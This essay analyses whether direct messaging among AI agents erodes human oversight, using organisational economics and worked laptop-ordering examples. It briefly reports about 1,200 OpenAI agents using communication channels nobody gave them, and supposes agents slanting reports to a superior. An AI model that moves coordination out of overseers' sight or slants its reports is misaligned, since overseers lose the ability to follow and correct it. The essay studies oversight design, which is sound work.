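# Does Cheap Machine-to-Machine Coordination Make AI Agent Networks Harder to Oversee?

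## What is the worry about AI agents that coordinate directly?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pursue a goal over many steps. It makes a plan, runs other software, looks at the results and revises the plan. Agents can also interact with online services, physical infrastructure and other agents over long periods without a person stepping in, according to an essay by Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva for SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says agents differ from earlier generative models because they act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

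Developers increasingly run several agents at once. An *agent network* is a set of agents that work at the same time and can affect one another through messages, shared files or shared systems. The *overseer* is the person or body responsible for noticing, understanding and, if necessary, stopping what the agents do. Agents in a large network can exchange thousands of messages in the time an overseer takes to read a few pages. The worry is that decisions will be made in those messages and no longer appear in the reports, tickets and meetings that people have used to keep track of work. Others expect oversight to become easier, because software can keep a copy of every message agents send each other.

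### How agents work together

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's programming tool, describes two arrangements. In the simpler one, a main agent starts helpers, and each helper does a job and returns the result to the main agent. In the other, a lead agent starts "teammates" that share a task list, pick up the next free task when they finish one, and write to each other by name. Each teammate has a mailbox, which is an ordinary file on the user's computer. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work.

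A *peer message* is a message that one agent sends directly to another. An *upward report* is a message to whoever is in charge, who in an agent network is often another agent. For example, when a Claude Code teammate finishes, the software sends its final answer to the lead agent. The user learns of the answer if the lead passes it on or if they open the teammate's transcript.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in something closer to a small company. A chief agent reads the task, decides what roles it needs, and can hire up to eight specialists, with titles such as "Data Engineer", and fire them. The agents post in topic channels on a message board much like Slack, and each one chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as snippets or not at all. They also send direct messages, keep longer documents in a shared archive, and can file structured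 reports to the chief agent. Any agent can read any teammate's *trace*, the full log of what that agent read, reasoned, wrote and did. Commercial products have similar parts. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* gives named agents a shared message board and adds a verifier that checks their work.

Agents can coordinate without sending messages. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks who spent four days building software that helps an airline recover from disruptions. They had told their agents to write plans into the shared code repository and, separately, to merge changes continually so that faults would show up early. As a side effect, each agent could see the others' plans, and the agents began to coordinate in a way no one had designed. When one marked a line as in progress, another would leave that line alone, wait, and then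 read the notes on how the work had turned out. Edwards-Alexander recognised this as a "blackboard", a shared memory that independent problem solvers read from and write to, which goes back to a system called Hearsay-II in 1980. When the engineers merged less often because constant merging was overloading their build system, the agents lost their running updates on one another. An overseer who looked only for messages would have missed the coordination, although all of it was in files that anyone on the project could open.

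### How large the networks are

Agent networks vary widely in size. Anthropic's account of a mathematical result that came out of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis describes 60 helper agents. Two developed the key ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 30 tried and failed to find new ones, and 13 worked as checkers. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for a Chinese product, advertises up to 300 agents under one main agent, in an organisation "designed by AI, not humans".

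The largest well-documented case is also mathematical. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. OpenAI divided its agents into groups, gave different groups different versions of the problem, and let agents communicate within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September 2026, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a computer-checked version took another 17 hours.

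People did steer the work. After nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. It also used Codex, another of its AI tools, to extract the most useful insights from each group and share them with other groups. But the agents sent far more messages than a team of people could follow in real time. Across all the groups on the problem, they sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or between eight and nine a second. They produced about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). That is some 48,000 tokens per message, so the messages were a small part of the agents' work. OpenAI states that it kept monitoring and isolation in place throughout, but it does not say how many of the messages a person read.

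### What an overseer needs

People can oversee a group, human or machine, only if they can find, read and understand a record of what happened while there is still time to act on it. A *legible channel* is a record or conversation that makes this possible.

Suppose a company needs 200 laptops. On Tuesday the purchasing manager and the head of IT meet and agree to pay $180,000 to a more expensive supplier that can deliver sooner. The finance director, who wasn't at the meeting, can cancel the purchase until the order goes out on Thursday. Now suppose two AI agents, one for purchasing and one for inventory, agree on the same purchase in six messages. In either case, the finance director's oversight can fail in four ways.

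| Requirement | How the meeting can fail | How the agents' exchange can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A record exists | Nobody takes minutes | The software deletes the messages when the session ends |
| It reaches a person | The minutes go into a folder the director never opens | The six messages sit in a log with 40,000 others |
| The person can understand it | The minutes read "option B, as per Jonas's sheet" | The last message reads "B ok, cap per v3", and only the agents have used v3 |
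| It arrives in time | The minutes go round on Friday | The order goes out two seconds after the last message |

Fixing one of these failures does not fix the others. A director may have a complete log but be unable to decode it, or may get a clear alert only after the supplier has shipped. The table also shows that the office is a poor benchmark for transparency, since the meeting can fail in every way listed.

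The *Singapore Consensus* includes auditability, legibility, interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles for managing agents. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds on an established psychological account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the relevant cues, comprehends what they mean and projects what will happen next. It argues that a person can effectively lose oversight of a task even while sharing an understanding of it with an agent, because the agent's plans and priorities keep changing after the two have agreed. This is a theoretical argument about one person paired with one agent. In a network, each agent's plans can also change in response to messages from other agents that the person has not seen.

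### The worry as a chain of claims

The worry comes down to four claims, each of which could turn out false while the ones before it hold:

1. Peer messages become cheap relative to human attention.
2. Decisions move to peer messages.
3. Records made for people thin out.
4. Oversight gets worse as a result.

The claim about cost is the easiest to quantify. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's commercial model. (The agents ran on an internal model whose costs are unknown.) That is $50 per million tokens, or half a cent to write a message of 100 tokens, plus the cost of the receiving agent processing it. A person needs about 20 seconds to read the same message, which is about 75 words. At an assumed $60 an hour, that costs 33 cents,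 more than sixty times what the message cost to write. The added expense comes entirely from the person's reading time, since writing a report for the finance director costs an agent no more than writing to another agent.

Agents might exchange thousands of messages about details and still bring every important decision to a person. To test whether agents are settling important decisions among themselves, a researcher would list those decisions, find the exchange that settled each one, and check whether a person took part. Software design strongly affects the answer. Claude Code, for example, lets a teammate agent draw up a plan and ask the lead agent for approval before it changes anything, but the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, which prompt the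 person when approval is needed. So nobody reviews the choice of approach at that point, though a person may still be asked about single actions. Agents may also find channels that nobody gave them, as about 1,200 OpenAI agents did in an incident that the evaluation group METR (2026) investigated.

Records for people might thin out even though reports take little effort to write, partly because many of those records were by-products. The purchasing manager and the head of IT write minutes partly to remember what they agreed, and the finance director benefits from being able to read them. Two agents that already have the exchange in their logs don't need minutes. Economists explain reporting lines partly as a way to save the time and effort of communicating, so there is some reason to expect those lines to weaken as communication gets easier. However, a company can instruct its agents to report,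 and can have them write far more reports than before. A fair test would count the reports sent up to people and also check their content, since a network could send more reports with less information in each.

The hardest claim to establish is that direct coordination itself makes oversight worse. Tom Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that governments should outlaw large swarms. If he is right about the limit, the problem may be the number of agents rather than the messages between them. A person in charge of 10,000 agents that never communicated couldn't keep track of them either. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare networks of the same size doing the same work, with and without direct messages. There are reasons to suspect that interaction also makes oversight harder. Boulanin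 and his co-authors at SIPRI point out that companies' safeguards typically address single models or agents, and that no framework requires or enables laboratories to test how their agents behave with those of other laboratories. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so their own staff may struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight.

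### The opposing case

Most of what people in an office say to each other is never recorded, so their managers have always relied on the small part that somebody chose to write down, usually afterwards and from the writer's own point of view. Agents' messages pass through software, which can store every one with its sender and the time. A trace also includes what the agent had read beforehand and the reasoning it wrote out while reaching a decision, which meeting minutes don't contain.

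Some oversight tools are already in ordinary products. A Claude Code user can open any agent teammate's transcript and message, interrupt or stop that agent. In the tool's "auto" mode, a classifier (an AI program that sorts its input into categories) reviews each message between agents before delivery and can block it. It also treats an agent's claim that the user has approved something as untrusted. A manager has no comparable way to screen what one employee says to another. In the organisation that Zarov and colleagues built, every agent can read every other agent's trace, and an overseer could have the same access with little new infrastructure.

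People don't have to do all the reading either. A *monitor* is an AI system that reads traces or messages and flags some of them for people. When models become cheaper to run, it costs less for agents to write messages and for the monitor to read them, but a human reader's time costs the same as before. No staff could read 130 billion tokens in four days, but machines had just written that many in the same time, which suggests that monitors could read them.

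People and agents can also use the same channel. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes staff and agents working in shared threads, "so anyone can pick up where anyone left off", with people setting the goals and reviewing the output. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in the arrangement looking good. Still, when a team does work this way, people can find the agents' working conversation, and nobody has to write a separate report for the overseer.

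In the laptop example, the purchasing software stores all six messages. Before any money is spent, a monitor detects that the agents chose the more expensive supplier, holds the order, and sends the finance director a plain two-sentence summary with a link to the messages. If the purchasing manager and the head of IT had agreed on the same purchase over lunch, the director might not have found out until the invoice arrived.

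## Why do organisations use reports, meetings and hierarchy, and what changes when communication gets cheaper?

In the laptop example, the finance director depends on minutes that two busy people wrote partly for themselves. Economists and management scholars have studied such arrangements for decades. Their starting point is that a person can take in only so much in a day, so a firm has to decide who tells what to whom. If reports and reporting lines exist mainly to save attention, they should change when communication gets easier, but their models differ on how.

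### Rules, referral and direct contact

The management scholar Jay Galbraith set out the information-processing view in a 1974 article, *Organization Design: An Information Processing View*. He defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information an organisation already has. If there is no gap, people can plan the work in advance. The wider the gap, the more information they have to share as they work.

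Rules let people coordinate with the least effort. If staff may buy any laptop under $1,000 from an approved supplier, nobody has to discuss the order. Cases the rules don't cover go up to a superior who can see both departments involved. That works while such cases are rare, but the superior falls behind once they become common.

Galbraith described two ways to relieve an overloaded hierarchy. A firm can reduce its need for information, for example by keeping 50 spare laptops so that delivery dates matter less, or by giving each unit everything it needs to work alone. Or it can increase its capacity to handle information, either with better systems for reporting upward or by letting people in different departments deal with each other directly. Direct contact moves a decision down to the people who have the information. Galbraith recommended this shift, and it was once ordinary management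 advice, although it worries people when AI agents are involved.

Firms have used direct contact sparingly because it takes a lot of time. In a *reporting tree*, each member communicates only with their own subordinates and one superior. A tree of 100 members has 99 links, since everyone except the person at the top has exactly one superior. If every member talked to every other, there would be 4,950 links (100 × 99 ÷ 2). Suppose each link requires a half-hour meeting between two people once a month. The tree would then take 99 hours of staff time a month, while the full network would take 4,950 hours, or 49.5 hours per member, which is more than a working week.

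Now suppose the 100 members are agents. At half a cent per message, the rate Willison's figures imply, writing one short message in each direction on all 4,950 links would cost about $50. Each agent would receive 99 messages, or just under 10,000 tokens, which is a small amount for a current model. A person would need 33 minutes to read them. The argument for a tree is therefore much weaker among agents than among people, but it still holds for any person who has to follow what the agents are doing.

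### Hierarchy as a way to work faster

Hierarchies can also save time on the work itself. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled managers as information processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to turn incoming information into a decision. Radner had earlier developed team theory, the mathematical study of decision makers who share a goal but know different things, with Jacob Marschak.

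Suppose a firm needs the total of 64 sales figures. One clerk who adds one figure per step needs 64 steps. Sixteen clerks can take four figures each and finish their subtotals in four steps. Eight of them then each add a neighbour's subtotal to their own in one more step. Four of those eight do the same, then two, then one, and the total is ready after eight steps in all. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the general formula for Radner's fastest design. With *N* items and *P* processors, the job takes *N*/*P* + log₂*P* steps, where log₂*P* is the number of times one must halve *P* to reach 1.

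| Clerks | Steps to add 64 figures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 8 | 11 |
| 16 | 8 |
| 32 | 7 |
| 64 | 7 |

The first 15 extra clerks save 56 steps and the next 48 save only one, because combining the subtotals takes longer as their number grows. The fastest design also differs from a normal organisation chart. The clerk who ends up with the grand total adds raw figures at the start, like everyone else, and then receives subtotals from four colleagues, covering 4, 8, 16 and 32 figures. If all 16 clerks instead reported to one boss who only combined their results, the boss would have to add 16 subtotals one after another, and the whole job would take 20 steps even with 17 people.

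The formula applies to jobs that people can split up and recombine in any order, such as adding figures or finding the largest one. Choosing a supplier because its delivery date suits another department's plans is harder to divide. Radner also assumed that nobody makes mistakes, an assumption Schulte and Grüner dropped. In their model, managers look for the best of *N* options by comparing them in pairs, and each comparison goes wrong with some fixed probability. Radner's design was still faster and more accurate than the two conventional hierarchies they tested. With 64 options and 16 managers, the best option has to survive at most seven comparisons, whereas if a single manager worked through the whole list, the first option would have to survive 63. But Schulte and Grüner assume that mistakes are independent of one another. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, in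 which case extra comparisons would filter out fewer errors.

Radner's processors all work at the same speed, but a person at the top of a network of agents works more slowly than the agents. Suppose an agent takes one second per step and a person takes a minute. If the person adds up the subtotals of all 16 agents, the job takes about 16 minutes. If the agents combine their work into four subtotals first, it takes about four minutes. If the agents do all the adding and the person only reads the answer, it takes 68 seconds, so an organisation designed purely for speed would give the person one number.

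### Specialisation and the cost of a link

Radner's clerks are interchangeable, but in Bolton and Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), people get faster at handling a type of information by specialising in it. Specialists then have to tell each other what they have found, and absorbing what others send takes time. Working together in a firm is worthwhile when the gain from specialising outweighs the time spent communicating. An earlier version of the paper, from 1992, describes designing an organisation as deciding "who is allowed to communicate with whom". Restricting access to some people can save everyone time.

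Faster communication should favour narrower roles and more hand-offs. Suppose one generalist needs ten minutes to check an invoice for both price and tax. Two specialists need three minutes each, but the second also has to spend five minutes reading the first one's notes. Splitting the job takes eleven minutes, so the firm keeps the generalist. If the notes take only one minute to read, splitting the job takes seven minutes and the firm hires the specialists. An auditor who later wants to know why someone approved an invoice then has to follow two people's work instead of one.

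Authority doesn't necessarily spread out when communication takes less time and effort. Bolton and Dewatripont showed that, in their model, efficient networks involve centralisation, and people delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded themselves. An agent is harder to overload than a person because its operator can start more copies of it, so a lead agent might combine more of the results itself than a human manager could.

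### Do decisions move up or down?

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that information technology would shrink middle management and move decisions to the top. Other writers have since predicted the opposite. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) helps explain how both could be right. In his model, workers handle routine problems and pass hard ones up to experts. They solve more problems themselves when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, but pass more up when it becomes easier to ask for help.

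Bloom, Garicano and colleagues later built an empirical study on this idea in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), which they illustrate with two jobs. A century ago, ambassadors could decide even matters of war and peace because consulting their government took too long. Easier communication turned them into something closer to spokespeople. Nurses, by contrast, gained authority, because better access to medical information now lets them diagnose and treat many complaints that once required a doctor.

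The version of the model in their 2013 discussion paper has two layers. A worker learns to solve the common types of problem and asks a manager about the rarer ones. Learning and the manager's time both cost money, so the firm does best if it trains the worker until learning one more type would cost as much as the manager's time it saves. When asking gets cheaper, the firm stops training earlier and more decisions go up to the manager. When learning gets cheaper, the worker learns more and decisions move down.

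The manager's time also limits the *span of control*, the number of workers or agents that one superior can handle. Let *q* be the share of problems that each worker passes up. Let *h* be the number of days a manager would need to answer every problem that one worker meets in a day. Then each worker uses *h* × *q* of the manager's day, and

span of control = 1 ÷ (*h* × *q*).

The table shows one case, in which the frequency of problems falls steadily from the most common type to zero for the rarest. At the start, a manager needs a full day to answer a full day's problems, and teaching a worker every type of problem costs 40% as much as the manager.

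| | Types the worker learns | Problems passed up | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 4% | 25 |
| Asking costs half as much | 60% | 16% | 12.5 |
| Learning costs half as much | 90% | 1% | 100 |

In this example, halving the time a manager spends on each question quadruples the number of questions, so each manager can handle only half as many workers. If the frequency of problems followed a different pattern, the number of questions might rise by less and the span could widen. Bloom and his co-authors therefore treat the effect of easier communication on span as ambiguous. They do predict that easier learning widens the span, because workers who know more ask fewer questions.

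A language model contains a lot of knowledge, and a developer can copy it into 1,000 agents without retraining each one. In Garicano's model, making knowledge so much easier to acquire would move decisions down to the agents, even if they never messaged each other. If fewer decisions reach people, the reason may therefore be that the agents know more and need to ask less, which makes the worry about peer messages harder to test.

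The model also depends on workers recognising the problems they can't solve. If an agent handles a hard case badly without noticing, it never asks the manager about it. The overseer therefore can't tell from a low rate of questions alone whether the agents are competent or overconfident.

### How many agents can one person handle?

The same formula gives a rough limit on how many agents one person can oversee. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks an hour and passes 2% of them to a person, who takes three minutes to decide each one. Each agent then takes up six minutes of the person's time per hour, so one person can handle ten agents. This is close to the limit Davenport suggested, although different assumptions would give a different number.

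One person handling 1,000 agents would have only 3.6 seconds an hour for each agent. If each case took three minutes, agents could escalate only 0.02% of their tasks, or one in 5,000. If they still escalated 2%, the person would have 1.8 seconds per case.

A person who spends three minutes on each case decides 20 cases an hour, however many agents there are. Those 20 cases are drawn from 1,000 tasks when there are ten agents, and from 100,000 tasks when there are 1,000 agents.

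Even ten agents is optimistic, because it leaves the person no slack. Cases tend to arrive in bunches, and some take longer than others. Under the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and varying handling times, a person with eight agents would take an average of 15 minutes to settle a case, including the wait, and a person with nine would take 30. With ten agents, the queue would keep growing. In the nine-agent case, an agent that kept working during those 30 minutes would finish 50 more tasks, some of which might depend on the answer.

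AI could shorten the time that each case takes, for instance by collecting the relevant documents and drafting a recommendation. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models how far that can go. Alex Farach works at Microsoft, though the paper gives his own views. In his model, each worker on a team uses up a fraction *c* of the manager's time, and that fraction falls as the firm invests in AI:

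*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) ÷ (1 + γ*K*)

Here *c*₀ is the fraction without AI, *K* is the amount of AI, γ is how effective it is, and *f* is a floor that AI can't lower. The largest team a manager can coordinate is 1/*c*, which grows without limit as *K* increases if *f* is zero, but can never exceed 1/*f* if *f* is positive.

As before, the overseer can handle ten agents, so each takes 10% of the overseer's time. If AI could cut this to 1%, with no floor on the time each agent needs, the overseer could handle 100 agents. But if 2% of the overseer's time per agent can't be compressed, the same tenfold cut applies only to the other 8%. Each agent then takes 2.8%, which allows about 36 agents. Further investment could not get the overseer past 50. Overseeing 1,000 agents would require a floor of no more than 0.1%, the same 3.6 seconds an hour.

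Farach's floor consists of what he calls fork decisions, which are consequential choices between materially different ways to proceed, where nobody can easily try the alternatives first. An editor deciding whether to run a contested story faces one. Where agents can try several options in parallel and discard the failures, as they often can with software, the choice is no longer a fork and AI can take it over. Farach cites a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues in which models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. He adds that the benchmark doesn't measure the floor, which his model assumes and nobody has yet estimated for real firms. He also says that applying the model to a person who supervises agents would need a separate test.

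*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever person or agent is cheaper, after counting the risk of errors, legal trouble and reputational damage. In this model, AI makes the hierarchy flatter if the firm can remove a layer of management without raising its lowest achievable cost. The model leaves out how people refer hard problems upward and who is accountable for the result. It can therefore show when a layer of managers is no longer worth its cost for getting tasks done, but not what the firm loses if those managers were also the people who noticed problems.

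### Evidence from factories and from early AI adoption

Bloom and his co-authors tested for Garicano's two effects in about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The researchers combined these answers into a score for each manager's autonomy. The interviewers asked separately whether workers controlled the pace and allocation of their tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. Data on each firm's software and networks came from a commercial database.

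They needed technologies that mainly make either knowledge or communication cheaper. For knowledge, they used enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that brings a firm's data on orders, stock, staff and finance together in one system. They also used computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, which help workers on the factory floor. For communication, they used intranets, the private networks that connect a firm's sites.

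| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | People reporting to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Higher | – | – |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | – | Higher | More |
| Intranet | Lower | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Plant managers with an ERP system had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than managers of similar plants without one, while those with an intranet had about 0.19 standard deviations less. These differences are modest for any one firm. Across an industry, a 21 percentage point rise in intranet use is associated with a fall in autonomy of 0.04 standard deviations, which the researchers estimate is comparable to the effect of cutting the share of college-educated staff by 38%.

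These are correlations, and centralised firms might be more likely to install intranets. The researchers therefore looked for factors that affected adoption but had nothing to do with how a firm was organised. For ERP, they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader SAP has its headquarters, because firms nearby tended to adopt earlier. For intranets, they compared countries with expensive and cheap telecommunications, and checked whether the difference mattered more in industries that rely heavily on intranets. Both methods supported the original findings, with stronger evidence for ERP than for intranets, but the researchers acknowledge that the link between these factors and adoption was weaker than they would have liked.

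The researchers also considered whether plant managers mainly used the intranet to settle things with each other rather than with headquarters, which is the possibility that matters most for agent networks. The managers' autonomy went down, when it should have gone up if they were coordinating among themselves and needed headquarters less. The researchers found no sign of a different pattern in firms where coordination should matter most, such as multinationals and firms in several industries.

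This counts against the idea that cheap communication always moves decisions to peers. However, the intranet made both kinds of link cheaper at once, so the study measured only the net effect. Headquarters gained as much from the new network as the plants did, and its staff could read what they received as fast as anyone else in the firm.

More recent data from firms that use AI point towards flatter organisations. Farach cites Ewens and Giroud (2025), who found in a sample of more than 3,100 US public firms that companies cut layers of management after adopting AI, and Babina and colleagues (2023), who found proportionally fewer middle and senior staff in firms that invested in AI. Fewer layers could mean that top managers now see more of what happens below them or that workers now decide more for themselves, and a count of layers can't distinguish between the two.

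### Which link gets cheaper?

An agent network has at least two kinds of superior, the lead agent and the person in charge. A worker agent can reach its lead agent as easily as it reaches its peers, so Garicano's model predicts that many questions will go up to the lead agent. The network would then be centralised much like the factories with intranets, but around a piece of software. The agents' organisation chart would show a healthy reporting structure, but few of the reports might reach a person.

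Large networks make this arrangement hard to avoid. If each manager supervised ten others, the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group would need 1,111 managers in four layers: 1,000 at the bottom, then 100, then ten, and one at the top. A company that filled all those posts with people would spend far more on managers than it saved by using agents. If agents fill the bottom three layers, the company needs only one human manager, who gets reports from ten lead agents on the work of all 10,000.

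*When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a firm whose division managers have private information and interests of their own. The more the divisions need to coordinate, the better the managers communicate with each other and the worse they communicate with headquarters. A manager who expects headquarters to impose a compromise has a reason to exaggerate what the division needs. As a result, it can be better to leave decisions to the divisions even when coordination is extremely important. AI agents don't have careers to protect, but developers often score them on separate goals. If a company rewards a purchasing agent for low prices and an inventory agent for full shelves, either might learn to slant its reports to a superior who settles their disputes. The model doesn't establish whether real agents do this, which would have to be tested.

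Messages between agents also have drawbacks beyond their price in tokens. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, points to the detail lost when one agent summarises its work for another, the gradual shift in meaning over several hand-offs, and the effort of checking the result. In simulations of 8,000 tasks and in tests with real language models, agent teams that imitated human organisations often did worse when their hand-offs lost information. Teams with a shared record of the work did better, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep good records. Those records still have to make sense to a person, and Liu treats the step from agents to human reviewers as a boundary with its own difficulties. Liu also warns that the internal organisation of a group of agents may be invisible unless someone builds in a way to observe it.

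The models therefore support the worry under fairly specific conditions. They predict that decisions will move away from people when agents become more knowledgeable or can communicate with each other more easily, while the time a person needs for each case stays the same. If that time also falls, Garicano's model predicts that decisions will move toward people, because it becomes worthwhile to ask them more often.

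Suppose that a two-sentence summary lets the finance director in the laptop example decide in 20 seconds instead of three minutes. The director can then settle 180 cases an hour instead of 20. That is still only 0.18% of the tasks of 1,000 agents, so it matters a great deal which cases the agents send.

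## What does an overseer stop learning when agents talk to each other directly?

When two departments disagree about an order and a manager settles it, the manager first hears from both. The manager learns what each department needs, even though neither was trying to keep the manager informed. If the departments settle it between themselves, the manager may see only the order. Team theory provides a way to quantify this loss of information.

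### A theory without an overseer

The economist Jacob Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, chose the team, whose members all share one goal, as a first step in studying organisations because it is a particularly simple form. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, explains what team theory added to economics. Economists already argued that firms and markets spread decisions around because sending information is costly. If it were free, everyone could send everything they knew to one office, which would work out the best plan. Yet the standard models covered only how to reach the perfect plan with as few messages as possible. They left out the possibility that a slightly worse plan with fewer messages might be better overall.

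*Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (Varaiya, 1972) summarizes the theory. The *information structure* specifies who knows what when each decision is made. A *decision rule* specifies what a member will do given each possible observation. The members agree in advance on the rules with the highest expected payoff, and that payoff is the value of the information structure. Subtracting the cost of observing and communicating gives its net value. A team can then compare, for example, the net value of holding a weekly meeting with that of holding none.

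Arrow's example shows how much a team can do without any messages. A product needs one unit of each of several resources. Each resource has a manager who knows only their own stock, and any unit can go to a less valuable use instead. The best rule is for every manager to hand over their stock up to the same fixed ceiling. With two managers, each holding between 0 and 100 units, and a unit of either resource worth a quarter of a finished product elsewhere, the ceiling is 50 and the expected payoff is worth 35.4 finished products. If both managers knew both stocks, it would be 41.7, so that information is worth at most about 6.3 finished products to the team. An overseer of this team would have no messages to read, but could still inspect the rule.

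The theory's best-known theorem comes from *Team Decision Problems*, by Radner and Marschak (1955), which appeared in a journal in 1962. The theorem covers teams in which no member's action changes what another member sees. If the payoff is quadratic and the uncertain quantities are normally distributed, there is exactly one best set of rules, in which each member's action is a linear function of what that member observes. *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner's 1972 book, looks more broadly at how best to provide information and divide it among people with common interests and beliefs.

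None of this work includes an overseer. When everyone has the same goal and follows the agreed rules, nobody needs to check on anyone else. Thomas Marschak's survey of such models, *Organization Structure* (2006), likens their members to "well-programmed robots".

### Two agents and a finance director

The following example adds an overseer to a two-member team. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature.

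One agent orders laptops for a company's London office and another orders them for Leeds. Let *x*₁ be London's need this month and *x*₂ be Leeds's, both in tens of laptops above or below the usual number. Each agent sees only its own office's need. The two needs are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so they typically differ from the usual number by about ten laptops. The agents choose orders *a*₁ and *a*₂ on the same scale, and the company's payoff is

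2(*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − 2*qa*₁*a*₂.

*q* measures how much the two offices' orders interfere with each other. If *q* is zero, each agent does best by ordering what its office needs. If it is positive, the payoff falls when both offices order more than usual in the same month, perhaps because the supplier runs short and charges both more. Suppose *q* is 0.5.

If the agents can't communicate, each has to assume that the other office's need is average, so it orders what its own office needs. The expected payoff is 2. If both agents know both needs, each also allows for the other's order, and the best orders are

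*a*₁ = (*x*₁ − *qx*₂) ÷ (1 − *q*²) and *a*₂ = (*x*₂ − *qx*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*²).

The expected payoff is then 2 ÷ (1 − *q*²), or 2.667, so sharing adds 0.667 before subtracting the cost of the messages. If London needs 20 extra laptops one month and Leeds needs 10, agents that can't communicate order exactly those numbers, for a payoff of 3. Agents that share what they know order 20 extra for London and none for Leeds, for a payoff of 4.

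The agents can share information through the finance director, who receives a report from each, works out the orders and sends each an instruction. That takes four messages, each costing *c*. Or they can share it directly with each other, which takes two messages, each costing *d*.

Suppose staff in the two offices did the ordering before the agents arrived. They had a routine for reporting to the director, so *c* was 0.1, but the offices rarely dealt with each other, so *d* was 0.3. Going through the director gave a net gain of 0.267, compared with 0.067 for direct contact. The staff therefore went through the director, who learned both offices' needs as a by-product, even if nobody at the company cared whether the director knew.

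Agents lower *d*, the cost of a direct message, to 0.01. The director reads no faster than before, so *c* is still 0.1. Direct exchange now leaves 0.647, and the director learns nothing. The switch to direct exchange happens when *d* falls below twice *c*, which is 0.2 here.

Not every direct message replaces a report. If the offices interfered with each other less, with *q* at 0.2, sharing would be worth only 0.083. The office staff wouldn't coordinate for that, whether it took four messages to and from the director or two to each other. The agents would, because coordinating costs them only 0.02. The director would learn nothing in either case, so counting the messages that bypass the director would overstate what the director has lost.

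Even a larger team could leave the director out by using a lead agent as its centre. If every office has to know every other office's need, *n* offices take *n*(*n* − 1) direct messages but only 2*n* through a centre. At these prices, direct exchange and the director cost the same with 21 offices, and the director is cheaper with more than that. With 30 offices, direct exchange would cost 8.7 and the director 6, but a lead agent whose messages cost 0.01 each would cost 0.6.

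### What the director can work out afterwards

The director may still see the agents' orders, which give some information about needs. If the director knows *q* and sees both orders, they can calculate both needs exactly, because London's need is *a*₁ + *qa*₂ and Leeds's is *a*₂ + *qa*₁. In the month above, the orders were 2 and 0, so London needed 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 and Leeds needed 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

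An invoice that shows only the combined order is less useful. Twenty extra laptops in total imply that the offices needed 30 extra between them, but the director can only guess that each needed 15. If the needs follow a normal distribution, knowing the total halves the variance of London's need, so the director's typical error falls from ten laptops to about seven.

| What the director sees | Variance of London's need that this removes |
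|---|---|
| Both orders | 100% |
| London's order only | 80% |
| The combined order only | 50% |
| Leeds's order only | 20% |
| No orders | 0% |

These figures assume that the agents followed the best rule and that the director knows how the offices affect each other. A director who thought *q* was 0.2 would conclude from the same two orders that Leeds needed four extra laptops instead of ten. The director also has to work backwards after the orders have gone out, whereas the reports used to arrive before.

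### A copy that nobody on the team would pay for

Each agent could remedy this by sending the director a copy of its message, but the director would then have to read two copies, at *c* each, or 0.2 in total.

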